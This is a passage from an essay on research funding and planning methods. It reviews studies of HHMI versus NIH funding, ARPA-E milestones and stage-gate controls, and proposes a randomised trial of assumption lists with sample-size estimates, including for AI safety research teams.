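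Evidence about the key assumptions check is even thinner. In 2016, Artner and her colleagues at RAND reviewed structured techniques in American intelligence and included a pilot study of finished intelligence reports. Reports that used such techniques generally considered a broader range of outcomes and implications than other reports. But analysts had chosen when to use the techniques, and may have used them for broader questions. Considering more outcomes also doesn't show that the reports were more accurate. The researchers recommended controlled experiments.

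Experiments on planning procedures mostly measure how many problems people think of, or how confident they feel, within an hour or so. Yanai and Lercher's gorilla experiment had the same limitation. Judging whether these procedures suit a research program requires knowing whether anyone later tests the doubtful premise, and what the group does when it turns out to be false.

### Scientists with more freedom, and projects with strict gates

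Studies of research funding follow real scientists for years. The best known, "Incentives and Creativity" (2011) by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared two ways of funding biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American foundation, appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction without asking. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, mostly pays for specific projects that last three to five years and have to show promising early results.

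The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and were funded mainly by NIH. It gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled the HHMI group's. After their appointment, HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also published 35 percent more papers that did worse in citations than their own least-cited earlier work.

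People often cite the last figure to show that freedom produces more failures as well as more successes, which is true in absolute numbers. But total output rose by about the same proportion as failures, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed (1.35 / 1.39 = 0.97), while the share in the top 1 percent rose by about 40 percent (1.96 / 1.39 = 1.41). These ratios are approximate because the three figures come from separate estimates. A poorly cited paper is also a mild kind of failure, and the study could not count projects that never led to a paper.

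Of all the comparisons, the one between HHMI and NIH scientists is closest to open-ended research, and it supports giving good scientists room to change their goals. It does not show that they would have done worse if they had written down their assumptions. HHMI did not forbid that, and some of its scientists may have been better than their NIH colleagues at finding doubtful premises. Waiting five years before evaluating scientists also gives them time to test a premise that they would have to assume under a three-year grant.

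ARPA-E, the American agency for high-risk energy research, combines flexibility with much closer supervision. Its program directors agree on milestones with each team, review progress every quarter, and can change the milestones, budget or end date, or stop the project. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used the agency's internal records to describe these practices in "Know When to Fold 'Em" (2020). Program directors revised projects routinely and ended them early less often.

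ARPA-E is useful evidence that a funder can set milestones without treating them as fixed. But a high rate of revision is hard to interpret, because the records look much the same whether a director changed a milestone in response to a discovery or to give a failing team more time. Goldstein and Kearney were describing how the agency works, so they had no comparison group of projects that received the same money without active management. Most of the agency's teams also know roughly what they want to make, such as a cheaper battery, and are uncertain mainly about how to make it.

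"Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products" (2008), by Rajesh Sethi and Zafar Iqbal, reports a survey of company managers about new products. Where companies enforced their review criteria more strictly, projects were less flexible and teams more often failed to learn from new information. These learning failures were associated with poorer sales of novel products. The study supports the worry about fixing criteria too early, but managers who remember a product as a failure may also remember its reviews as rigid, and companies may review projects more strictly when they already look doubtful.

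In all these comparisons, several things differ at once.

| Comparison | What might explain the result besides freedom to change goals |
|---|---|
| HHMI and NIH scientists | More money, longer horizons, prestige, and HHMI's skill at choosing people |
| ARPA-E's active management | The agency's choice of projects, its expert directors and its practical aims |
| Strict and loose stage gates | The company's culture, the quality of the product and managers' memories |

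Matching scientists by their earlier publications removes some of the differences between those funded by HHMI and those funded by NIH, but not the ones HHMI's reviewers noticed in an interview. Even a perfect comparison would measure the combined effect of every difference in how HHMI and NIH fund research, so a funder that could afford to copy only one part of HHMI's approach would not know which to choose. None of these studies isolates the effect of surfacing assumptions, because no funder required it of one group but not of a similar group.

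### A trial that would settle more

A funder could separate the effect of surfacing assumptions from the effect of freedom by varying each independently. It would first choose the research groups, then randomly assign them to four conditions, giving every group the same money for the same number of years.

| | Needs permission to change its goal | May change its goal freely |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning, with outside advice | A | B |
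| A list of assumptions, revised every six months | C | D |

Comparing C with A would show what the list does for a group whose goal is hard to change. Comparing D with B would show what it does for an open-ended program. If critics are right that such methods suit only fixed goals, the list should help more in the left-hand column than in the right. That difference is

(D − B) − (C − A)

where each letter stands for the average result of its condition.

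The groups without a list should spend as much time with outside advisers as the groups with one. Otherwise, any benefit might come from an intelligent stranger's questions rather than the list. Groups with a list would mark which premises are load-bearing and when they will test each one, but the funder would promise not to end a project because a listed premise failed. A later trial could add binding abandonment criteria, because testing them together with the lists from the start would not show which had made the difference.

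The trial should begin once every group has a plan with a budget but can still change it easily. Before random assignment, independent analysts would read every plan, mark the premises they consider most vulnerable and seal their answers. Researchers could then measure how soon each group tested those premises, whether or not it had made a list of its own. Years later, they could check which marked premises had failed and which failures the analysts had missed.

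The final results should cover people as well as projects. If a group stops a project after a year and makes a discovery on its next one, a record of the original project would show only a failure. Coali and colleagues avoided this problem by asking founders what they had started since. For research, a panel could judge each group's best work after five and ten years without knowing which trial condition the group was in. The panel could also count the money spent on work that depended on a premise already known to be false.

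Such a trial would have to be large, because important discoveries are rare. For the usual standards (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm), the number of research groups needed on each side of a comparison is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. If lists raised the share of groups that make an important discovery from 10 to 15 percent, the trial would need about 680 groups with lists and 680 without. Detecting whether the benefit differs by the same five points between free and restricted groups would take four times as many in total, or roughly 5,500.

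The time until a group tests its most doubtful premise is easier to study, because every group provides a measurement. If lists shortened that time by 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate effect, a trial could detect it with about 200 groups. Detecting an equally large difference in the benefit between free and restricted groups would take about 800, which a large public funder could manage. Earlier testing is only a proxy for better research, but if lists did not change when groups tested their premises, there would be little reason to expect them to change what the groups discovered.

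AI safety has far fewer groups to study. A trial with 20 groups on each side could reliably detect a change in success rates only if it were as large as a rise from 30 to 70 percent. To get around this, a trial could have each team carry out several short projects, some with the method and some without. Peabody (2017), in *Improving Planning*, used a similar design with 52 Army cadets, who worked in teams on six timed field exercises. Half of the planning used a premortem and half used the standard military procedure.

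Repeated projects let researchers compare the same team's work with and without the method, which avoids many differences between teams. But a team that has learned to look for hidden assumptions may keep doing so when it is supposed to plan in the ordinary way, which would make the method look less useful than it is. Short projects also leave out premises that take years to test, so this kind of trial would suit work such as building an evaluation better than a search for a new theory of alignment.
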